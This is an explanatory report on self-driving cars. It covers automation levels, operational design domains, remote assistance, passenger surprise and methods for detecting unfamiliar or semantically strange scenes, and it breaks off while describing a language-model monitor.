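# Self-driving cars that ask for help in unfamiliar situations and avoid surprising their passengers

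## The car, its supervisor and its user

A self-driving car can do all of the driving for at least part of a trip, with no human steering or watching the road. Companies such as Waymo run fleets of these cars as driverless taxis, or robotaxis, and a private car can have the same ability on certain roads. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

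A self-driving car can fail people even when none of its parts break. Its software can misread a situation and keep driving without alerting anyone, or make a safe maneuver that still frightens a passenger. Work on detecting unfamiliar situations comes mostly from machine learning, while work on what passengers expect comes mostly from research on human-robot interaction. Both problems can arise in the same car within a few seconds of each other.

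### Levels, limits and stopping

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. In it, SAE International, an association of transport engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
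|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most, warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
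| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving, in certain conditions, and can stop safely by itself | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. A level records what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not how well it does it. For the person at the wheel, the most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives the rule for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

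SAE International calls the hardware and software that drive a car at Level 3 or above an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS at Level 3 or 4 works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it for. An ODD can specify kinds of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day, or features such as clear lane markings, and all the specified conditions must hold at once. Some of them change during a drive. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature can rely on its map and the car ahead over a short stretch of worn paint, but when the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

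When a trip cannot or should not continue, a person or the ADS can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, to reduce the risk of a crash. At Level 3, the human may have to do this. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to do it alone, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the car's current lane.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a "minimal risk maneuver" such as stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback can be unsafe. Stopping is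 therefore an incomplete policy for a car that meets something it cannot interpret.

### Remote help, and who receives it

SAE International defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a distant human gives to a driverless car when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still does all of the driving. In one of SAE's two examples, a car comes upon unannounced road construction, signals that it cannot proceed, and receives a new path around the site. In the other, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The construction site is within the car's operational design domain (ODD), so a car can need help even in conditions it was designed for.

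In remote driving, by contrast, a human performs part or all of the driving in real time, by steering, braking or accelerating, and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, that SAE International counts even a person in the back seat who parks the car with a key fob as a remote driver, whereas several other bodies require the person to be outside the vehicle. Their examples of remote assistance include classifying an object, interpreting another road user's hand gestures and authorizing a maneuver that the ADS has proposed.

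Either kind of help depends on a wireless connection. Brettin and colleagues describe a remote operator guiding a car through a construction site outside the ADS's ODD. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS isn't designed to work there.

SAE International uses "user" for anyone with a role in driving automation, from the driver to the remote assistant, and reserves "supervise" for a driver who watches over a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. To discuss help and surprise, this report uses the terms differently. The supervisor is the human the car turns to for help, whether at a remote desk or in the driver's seat, and the user is the person the car is driving.

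One person can be both. Consider a Level 3 feature that drives in freeway traffic jams while the owner, in the driver's seat, answers messages. The car reaches a crash scene that it cannot get around and issues a takeover request, a signal asking the owner to resume driving. The ADS goes on driving for at least several seconds, and then the owner steers past the wreck. Whoever felt the car brake is also the one who must decide what to do about it. (A Level 4 car with a driver's seat may likewise invite its occupant to drive, but it has to be able to stop by itself if the occupant is asleep.)

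In a robotaxi, the supervisor and the user are strangers. The remote assistant who answers the car's requests for help sees the street through its cameras and may know nothing about what the passenger expects. The passenger experiences the maneuver that follows from the answer, but may never learn that the car consulted anyone. The passenger's only part in operating the car is asking it to stop, and the ADS may delay doing so.

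*Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, notes that users also differ in driving style, personality and attitude to risk, and that there are differences between and within countries. Each user relies on a mental model, a working idea of how the car behaves and why. Because people see little of how the software works, they tend to generalize from a few experiences and may credit the car with abilities it does not have.

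### Unknown to whom?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses hazards that arise without any malfunction in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers systems that work as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's list of possible causes of hazardous behavior includes the inability to perceive the environment correctly and unexpected behavior that stems from the decision-making algorithm or from "divergent human expectations". A gap between what the car does and what people expect it to do can therefore affect safety as well as comfort.

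The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know of the scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car as well as the scene. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out from between two parked vehicles. This scenario is hazardous in the ISO sense if the approaching car behaves hazardously in it, so the same scene can be harmless with a better car.

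Engineers aim to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3, and scenarios move between areas as they learn. Suppose a simulation reveals a layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Under the procedure in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), this is a discovery from Area 3. Engineers then treat it as an Area 2 scenario, and it moves to Area 1 once a modification brings the risk to an acceptable level. Nobody can find every such scenario before release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 therefore also requires monitoring of cars in service and evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets set criteria.

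Madala and Do (2021) argue in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that what the running car can recognize is separate from what its engineers know. The engineers may never have considered a pedestrian in a reflective costume, but the car's software may still detect one, since models are trained to generalize to cases outside their data. Conversely, every engineer knows what a pedestrian is, yet a detection model can find a pedestrian in one camera frame and miss the same person in the next. A car can also disregard correct information. If its software ranks cameras above lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it may ignore a pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

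For a car that asks for help, the second viewpoint matters most. Engineers may have already classified "worker directs traffic by hand" under Area 2 and chosen a remedy, which is to stop and consult a human. ISO 21448 lists measures of this sort under "Handing over authority". But the remedy takes effect only if the software detects, while the car is driving, that it cannot interpret the scene. Madala and Do would call such a scene a known unknown, and their example is a monitor that runs alongside a machine learning model and identifies when the model is uncertain of its input. An unknown unknown does not trigger a monitor, so the car keeps driving without asking for help.

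### Unexpected, alarming, uncomfortable, dangerous

A maneuver is unexpected if it differs from what the user thought the car would do, based on their mental model of it. Human-factors researchers call the resulting experience automation surprise. A maneuver is alarming if the user feels in danger, and uncomfortable if the motion is physically unpleasant, as hard braking is. It is dangerous if it makes harm more likely or more severe, regardless of how anyone in the car feels.

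A car's behavior can be surprising, frightening, uncomfortable or dangerous without being any of the other three. If a car gently turns off an empty road one street earlier than usual, the turn is only surprising. A passenger who is afraid of heights may find a cliff road frightening every week, even though the ride is smooth, the car stays well away from the edge and the passenger knows every bend. The spiral ramp of a parking garage makes some people queasy without surprising or frightening them. A car may also slow softly to a halt in its lane just past a bend, as its passenger has seen it do many times before. This is dangerous if a truck is coming up from behind, even though the passenger sees no reason to worry.

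Several often occur together. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), San Francisco resident Elliot Slade describes a frightening ride along Highway 101. When the car reached a construction zone, he says, "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away." Slade had good reason to be afraid. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed highway construction zones.

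Still, passengers' alarm is a poor gauge of danger in general, because the passenger in the calm stop past the bend would never complain. Solving one problem may also leave another unsolved. Smoother braking reduces discomfort but may leave the surprise as it was, while a spoken announcement can remove the surprise without making the maneuver any safer. However, a wrong expectation can itself create danger, even in a car with working controls. ISO gives the example of a driver who believes that a function is on when it is off.

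### A road worker at the center line

Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a two-lane road while its only passenger reads. A crew has dug up the lane ahead, and there is no temporary traffic light. A worker in a bright vest holds back the oncoming traffic with one hand and uses the other to wave the robotaxi across the solid center line into the oncoming lane.

The software has very probably processed many people, vests, cones and center lines, but in this scene they combine to mean something unusual, that a person on foot has suspended a rule painted on the road. Elsewhere, the same arm movement might be a greeting to a colleague. Real fleets have had trouble with such instructions. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports a November 2026 recall over the cars' handling of closed freeway lanes and of manually controlled intersections, where drivers may have to follow a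 police officer and disregard the posted rules.

A car can be said to know that it does not understand a scene if a signal in its software marks its interpretation as unreliable and changes what the car does next. A car with such a signal can stop before the roadworks and ask for help. A remote assistant then looks through the cameras, recognizes the worker's gesture and approves a path across the line. A car without the signal might treat the worker as a pedestrian and wait indefinitely for them to cross, or mistake the space between two cones for a lane and drive into the excavation. Passengers and people outside the car can mistake a confident error for competent driving until quite late.

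The other question is whether the car's next move will startle the passenger. The passenger has been reading and hasn't seen the hole or the worker. When they last looked, the car was in its own lane. Now they look up and find it on the wrong side of the road, facing a row of vehicles. The crossing may be correct, slow and smooth, and therefore safe and comfortable, but the passenger didn't expect it and will very likely be alarmed. Someone who had been watching the road would have expected the same movement and perhaps not been bothered by it.

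Getting help with an unfamiliar situation can lead the car to surprise its passenger. The remote assistant's answer is correct, but it sends the car across the line while the passenger is unprepared. If the car instead misread the worker's gesture and rolled gently on toward the excavation, the passenger would have no reason to look up from reading. If the passenger were in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, a takeover request would leave them a few seconds to both recover from the surprise and interpret a gesture that the software could not.

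## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A car that asks for help with unfamiliar scenes needs a detector, software that scores each input and flags the scene when the score crosses a threshold. The confidence that the perception software already attaches to its answers is a poor guide to whether a scene is unfamiliar, because of the way neural networks learn.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

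A neural network that classifies objects computes a raw score z for every class on its list. It then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or cyclists, and a horse-drawn carriage comes into view. If the raw scores for the three labels are 6, 2 and 1, the softmax gives "car" a probability of about 98%. That figure only compares the three labels with one another. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so they can't all be close to zero, even when all three labels are wrong.

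Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels on the examples engineers have collected, but it does little to determine what the network computes for inputs far from those examples. Developers often assume that data on the road will follow the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. An out-of-distribution input violates this assumption.

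When object-detection software misses a pedestrian, it may give no confidence score for that pedestrian, because it has no candidate detection to score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether low confidence could warn that a lidar-based object detector had missed something. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Low confidence scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, so they usually also contain another object that the detector located with high confidence.

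When a model's confidence is low, the right response depends on the cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. More data does not remove uncertainty caused by noise. If spray from a truck hides whether a distant shape is a cyclist or a post, training on a thousand more pictures of spray will not reveal which it is. A network that gives each answer 50% may have correctly learned that such images are ambiguous. Slowing down for a clearer view may help with the spray, but to handle the unfamiliar carriage, the car needs help from someone who knows what it is.

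A car also can't find unfamiliar inputs just by checking that it is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings engineers chose.

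### Disagreement among models

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train several networks for the same task, starting each from different random values or giving each a different sample of the data. The networks learn similar answers where training examples are plentiful, but their answers tend to diverge far from those examples, where the data does little to constrain them. All the networks in this ensemble receive the same sensor data, and the variance of their outputs is the score for how unfamiliar the input is. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes a standard version with five networks. An alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network but may run it up to 100 times, switching off random parts each time.

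Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner around this kind of disagreement and named it robust imitative planning. They trained each network on a random resample of recorded expert driving. Given a scene x and a candidate trajectory y, network k computes qₖ(y | x), the likelihood that an expert would drive that way. The planner looks for the trajectory that maximizes

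minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)

The first term is the lowest score that any of the networks gives a trajectory. The second rewards trajectories that end near the goal G. The researchers illustrate the first term with three networks and three trajectories. The first two trajectories end in disaster.

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
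| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Network 1 alone would choose Trajectory 1, and Network 2 alone would choose Trajectory 2. The worst-case rule picks Trajectory 3, the only one that every network rates at least 0.3. A milder version of the planner averages the log-likelihoods instead of taking the lowest. Both versions detect unfamiliar scenes by the variance of the log-likelihoods for the chosen trajectory.

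Existing driving benchmarks let planners train on the same scenarios they are later tested on, so the team built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. The planners learned from demonstrations in a single simulated town, then drove ten times in each of 27 test scenes. These scenes included roundabouts, hills and turns at odd angles, none of which had occurred in training. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without an infraction.

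| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The average and worst-case versions beat the other planners on turns, hills and roundabouts, and the differences between those two versions are within the margins of error. In the busy town, a planner that had access to the simulator's true state, which no real car could have, did slightly better, with 65.5%. Caution helped, but even the best planner failed on more than half of its roundabout trips.

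To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes per method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but a single model's likelihood was not. Kuhn's review gives 97.5% as the share of crashes the method detected, but in the original results that number is the success rate on hills. The planner also made smaller errors than competing methods on nuScenes, a collection of real drives in Boston and Singapore. That test did not isolate unfamiliar scenes, because the researchers could not control how the organizers had divided the data.

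One variant of the planner requests a trajectory from an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold. It then follows the trajectory, stores the example and updates the networks. Filos and colleagues propose setting the threshold on separate data so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous scenes. On the hardest CARNOVEL scenes, the success rate rose as the number of demonstrations grew from zero to three. The expert in these trials was CARLA's autopilot, which answers instantly and has access to the simulator's state, so the trials don't measure how well a person would answer. The researchers also warn that a network updated this way can lose what it learned earlier.

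The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, because they usually share a design and most of their training data. If the data lack whatever distinguishes an ambulance from a large white car, every member may agree to keep driving. Using two very different systems reduces this risk. Kuhn describes an experiment by Fridman and colleagues, who ran a separately designed steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. Disagreement between the two predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. The drawback is that the second system also has to drive well.

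### Distance in feature space

The inner layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and images with similar content tend to get similar features. To build a distance detector, engineers pass the training images through the network and record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features f, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

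D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that is 5 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 5, but the same deviation on the second gives a distance of 0.5. If two features normally rise and fall together, an image in which one is high and the other low gets a large distance, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

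A single mean suits data that form one cluster, but driving data form many, such as night streets and sunny highways. Newer detectors therefore estimate how densely the training data fill each region of feature space, and treat inputs in low-density regions as unfamiliar. A Gaussian mixture models the data as several overlapping clusters. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, from which the detector can calculate the density at any point.

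These scores can only be as good as the features they use. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance and plain confidence both scored below 15 on a set of complex road scenes, on a scale where 100 means finding every anomalous object with no false alarms. Kuhn cites earlier work in which density models gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. The road worker waving a robotaxi across the center line is another difficulty because the vest, the cones and the road may all have ordinary features. This is one reason researchers are interested in using language models as monitors.

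A scene's novelty is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether novelty predicts errors in LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were off by more than half a meter on average. Novelty scores reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. A predictor trained on examples of failure reached 0.78 using the network's internal features, and 0.825 using only the finished map. A detector that measures only distance from the training data will therefore send a supervisor some scenes the car could have handled, and miss some ordinary-looking scenes it could not handle.

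### Errors in reconstruction and prediction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary driving, it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly, so the average difference between the original and rebuilt pixels can serve as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is. Kuhn describes how Richter and Roy used this score on a small self-driving car that had learned to drive in the hallways of certain buildings. The car flagged every new hallway and switched to slower, safer driving. But the new buildings often looked very different from the ones it had trained in, down to the color of the floor. Kuhn points out that real roads look more alike, and that what is new on them is often small and brief.

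Other detectors predict what will happen next, then compare the prediction with what actually happens. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) scores each road user by adding the error in position to half the error in speed. A van that ends up 2 meters from its predicted position and 4 meters per second faster than predicted scores 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The method then combines the scores of all road users in the scene, for example by taking the largest.

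Some motion is hard to predict even in normal traffic. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which concerns robots, therefore divides each prediction error by the model's predicted spread, so that a large error counts for less when the model forecast a wide range of outcomes. It then averages the results over several time steps and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the errors in normal operation. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) scores reconstruction error and uncertainty about future motion separately, to distinguish strange images from strange movement.

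These detectors can miss an unfamiliar object, because an autoencoder may rebuild it accurately from familiar edges and textures. They can also raise false alarms, because a busy but ordinary intersection may produce large prediction errors. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) tested whether prediction error could pick out complex scenes, such as unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians, which made up 43.6% of 1,322 scenarios. The average precision was 0.512, compared with about 0.436 for a random ranking. A network with random weights reached 0.489, so training added very little. Prediction error also gives a late warning, because the car can measure it only after the event.

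### Learning from past failures

The detectors described so far look for unfamiliar inputs, which may not be the dangerous ones. A failure predictor instead learns from recorded failures. Kuhn, who worked with BMW, used disengagements, cases in which a human operator had to resolve a situation that the automated system could not. He trained three classifiers to distinguish data recorded before disengagements from data recorded on uneventful drives. The classifier that used speeds, steering angles and other vehicle data was 78.8% accurate, the one that used planned trajectories 79.6%, and the one that used camera images 85.1%. Combining them raised the accuracy to 89.1%. The combination still predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the uneventful sequences.

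A seven-second warning is useful, but the predictor can only learn kinds of failure that have already been recorded. Interventions are also imperfect labels, because a nervous driver may take over from a car that was doing fine, and drivers don't intervene when they fail to notice an error.

A good predictor doesn't necessarily need access to the driving software's internal features. Advani and colleagues also studied VAD, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. A predictor that used VAD's internal features had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to those inputs did not clearly improve the predictor.

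Researchers at MIT and Microsoft used human feedback to find failures that the software could not notice. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car that trains in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car has no feature that separates an ambulance from a large white car, so its software represents both situations as the same state. The researchers define a state as a blind spot if the action the car has learned would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the state represents.

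The feedback can be demonstrations, in which a person drives while the software compares their actions with its own plans, or corrections, in which the person takes over when the car does something unacceptable. Both produce conflicting labels when different situations look the same to the software. For example, the car may pass nine large white cars without trouble and then fail to pull over for an ambulance. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, explains that a majority vote would label all ten encounters safe. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a crowdsourcing method that alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how often each kind of observation is wrong.

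A second model then uses these results to estimate the probability of a blind spot in states without feedback. The estimate is based on features available to the car, perhaps the size and color of nearby vehicles, so it depends on blind spots correlating with those features. When the probability is high enough, the car asks a human what to do.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, with a program standing in for the human. In a version of *Flappy Bird* with hidden dangers, a player that never asked for help averaged −316, and one that always asked averaged about 13. When the simulated overseer objected only to serious errors, a player trained on corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, closing more than half of that gap. But a player trained on demonstrations with a later review asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking.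 The demonstrator had flown safely from the start, and the review had marked those early states as safe, so the player did not ask for help and then flew too high. A car trained on hours of flawless human driving may likewise learn little about the situations its own decisions would create.

### The strongest detectors of 2025 and 2026

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. Its detector takes features from two large, general-purpose vision networks and estimates their density with normalizing flows. It then averages the resulting scores within each object's outline and lowers them wherever another network recognizes ordinary background such as road or sky. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of density estimate to whole images to decide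 whether a scene is unfamiliar.

The monitor in *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner's internal representations of other road users, the car and the map to estimate whether a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route will occur within two seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues aim more narrowly to identify frames in which the object detector has missed something ahead of the car.

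| Detector | Target | Test data | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delić and colleagues | Small obstacles on the road | SMIYC ObstacleTrack | 95% of pixels | 0.04% of pixels |
| Delić and colleagues | Unfamiliar objects in video, after training on another dataset | ISSU | 95% of pixels | 20.4% of pixels |
| Keser and colleagues | Images with unexpected objects on the road | Lost and Found | 84% of images | 5% of images |
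| Keser and colleagues | Images taken in real rain | ACDC | 65% of images | 5% of images |
| Liang and colleagues | Failures of three planners within two seconds | Bench2Drive (simulated) | 50% to 73% of failures | 5% of frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Frames with a missed object | nuScenes | 95% of frames | 75.9% of frames |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. In an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a false alarm rate of 0.04% amounts to about 840 pixels, enough to resemble an object if they lie together. The detector also takes 7.7 seconds to process an image of that size on a workstation graphics card, while a car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour would cover more than 100 meters.

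Methods for detecting whether a whole scene is unfamiliar have improved a great deal. In a comparison by Keser and colleagues, their method missed 16% of the Lost and Found images, while seven older methods missed between 43% and 97% at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Unfamiliarity is modestly linked to actual errors. When the researchers kept only the most familiar quarter of a set of Indian street scenes, the accuracy of a network that labels every pixel rose from 43.6 to 49.4 on a 100-point scale.

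Failure prediction is harder, and its success depends partly on how researchers choose the threshold. The rates in the table for Liang and colleagues use thresholds picked on the test routes, which nobody could do for a car on the road. With thresholds fixed in advance, their monitor caught 43.7% of one planner's failures, while a simpler monitor caught 60.1% with slightly fewer false alarms. The simpler monitor measures how much the car's recent plans and controls change from moment to moment. Liang and colleagues' monitor still did better on the other two planners. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a detector in service has to work at one. In that benchmark, Mahalanobis distance and other methods ranked some kinds of anomaly well but still produced many false alarms at a practical threshold.

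### When almost every flag is false

Even a much better detector could raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million scenes, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, would be correct.

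If the detector judges one scene per second, the car meets an unfamiliar scene about once every three hours, and the detector raises 36 false flags an hour. Catching all 100 unfamiliar scenes would raise the share of genuine flags only to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%. At the rates Keser and colleagues achieved on Lost and Found, about 1 flag in 600 would be genuine.

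Combining results from several frames can recover some of this loss. Suppose the car acts only after three flags in a row. If the errors in successive frames were independent, the false alarm rate would drop from one in a hundred to one in a million, while detection would fall only from 95% to about 86%. Nearly 99% of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

Successive frames are far from independent, however. An odd shadow that triggers a false flag in one frame will probably do so in the next. If each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance

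σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging ten frames cuts the standard deviation by about 68% if the frames are uncorrelated, but by only 9% if their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, averaging more frames can't cut it by more than 11%. Yatbaz and colleagues measured similarly small gains. Using four frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 81.8% to 75.9%. Waiting for more frames also delays the car's response. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car that needs three flags half a second apart travels about 14 meters between the first and the last.

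The other remedy is to ignore whatever cannot affect the planned path. A strange sculpture on a lawn may be unlike the training data, but the car can drive past it without help. Yatbaz and colleagues count a missed object only if it is at most 50 meters ahead and within 5.5 meters to either side. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, on a set of road hazards, a training-free method with a spatial filter had a pixel false alarm rate 24.5 percentage points lower than a similar training-free method.

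If such a filter removed nine-tenths of the false flags in the example and kept every genuine one, about 1 flag in 12 would be genuine. That is still a lot of false alarms, but perhaps few enough for a second, slower check. However, the filter can also remove genuine flags. An ambulance approaching on a side street is outside a narrow corridor until it is very close. The planned path also comes from the same software that may have misread the scene. If the car has mistaken the gap between two cones for a lane, a filter built around its path will treat the worker waving it the other way as less relevant.

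### What a test score leaves out

The people who build a test set choose which unfamiliar inputs to include, and the detection rate applies only to those. *AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of eight anomaly detectors, describes the range of possible road hazards as "virtually unbounded", so no test set can cover them all. A detector that does well on one kind of unfamiliar input may not do as well on a similar kind. The best detector in Keser and colleagues' study caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of the images taken in real rain.

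Even for hazards of a known kind, a perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose a detector misses each unfamiliar scene with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n scenes without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. After n trials with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A detector that catches all 300 unfamiliar scenes in a test could still miss up to 1% of such scenes. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 scenes with no misses.

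Unfamiliar scenes are hard to collect. If 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the car records one scene per second, collecting 3,000 of them takes more than 8,000 hours of driving. Someone also has to find them without relying on the detector under test, because a test set built from its flags would leave out the scenes it missed.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the car will meet later. Three hundred frames of one fallen mattress are closer to one trial than to 300. If all 300 scenes show objects lying on the road, the 1% bound applies only to such objects, not to a worker who waves traffic across a solid line. Conformal prediction, which can set a detector's threshold to meet a chosen error rate, depends on similar assumptions.

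## Detecting scenes whose meaning is strange

Some scenes mislead a car even though every object in them is ordinary. Tesla cars have switched off their Autopilot driver assistance because of trucks carrying unlit traffic lights, and have braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. The software had arguably identified the objects correctly, and it followed a sound rule, since a car should normally obey traffic lights and stop signs.

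*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such a scene a semantic anomaly. Each part is familiar to the software, but the parts combine in an unusual way that changes what the car should do. A worker waving a robotaxi across a solid center line is another example.

### Ordinary objects in a strange relation

Suppose traffic lights appear in one camera frame out of five and trucks in one out of four. Frames that contain both are also common, about one in twenty if the two are unrelated, but traffic lights lying on a truck are rare. A detector that scores each object separately would find nothing unusual in such a scene. A detector that scores the whole image may do little better, because the lights' position on the truck may hardly change the image's features.

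Confidence scores don't solve the problem either. A perception model with perfectly calibrated uncertainty could still assign a high probability to "stop sign" when the camera points at the billboard, and in a sense it would be right, because the billboard does show one. More training data helps only if the data labels the relevant distinction. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that common driving datasets, such as BDD100K, don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore.

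People easily make sense of these scenes because they know that trucks transport things and that billboards show pictures. Large language models learn from human writing, which contains much of this knowledge, so Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether one could serve as a monitor alongside the driving software.

### The 2023 monitor

Twice a second, the monitor passed a camera image to an object detector that can search for anything named in words. The detector listed the objects it found and briefly described where each one was, such as "near the road". The monitor inserted this list into a prompt that led the language model to go through the objects step by step and assess whether any of them might cause the car to behave wrongly or unsafely. The monitor needed no examples of past failures and had no access to the inner workings of the driving software.

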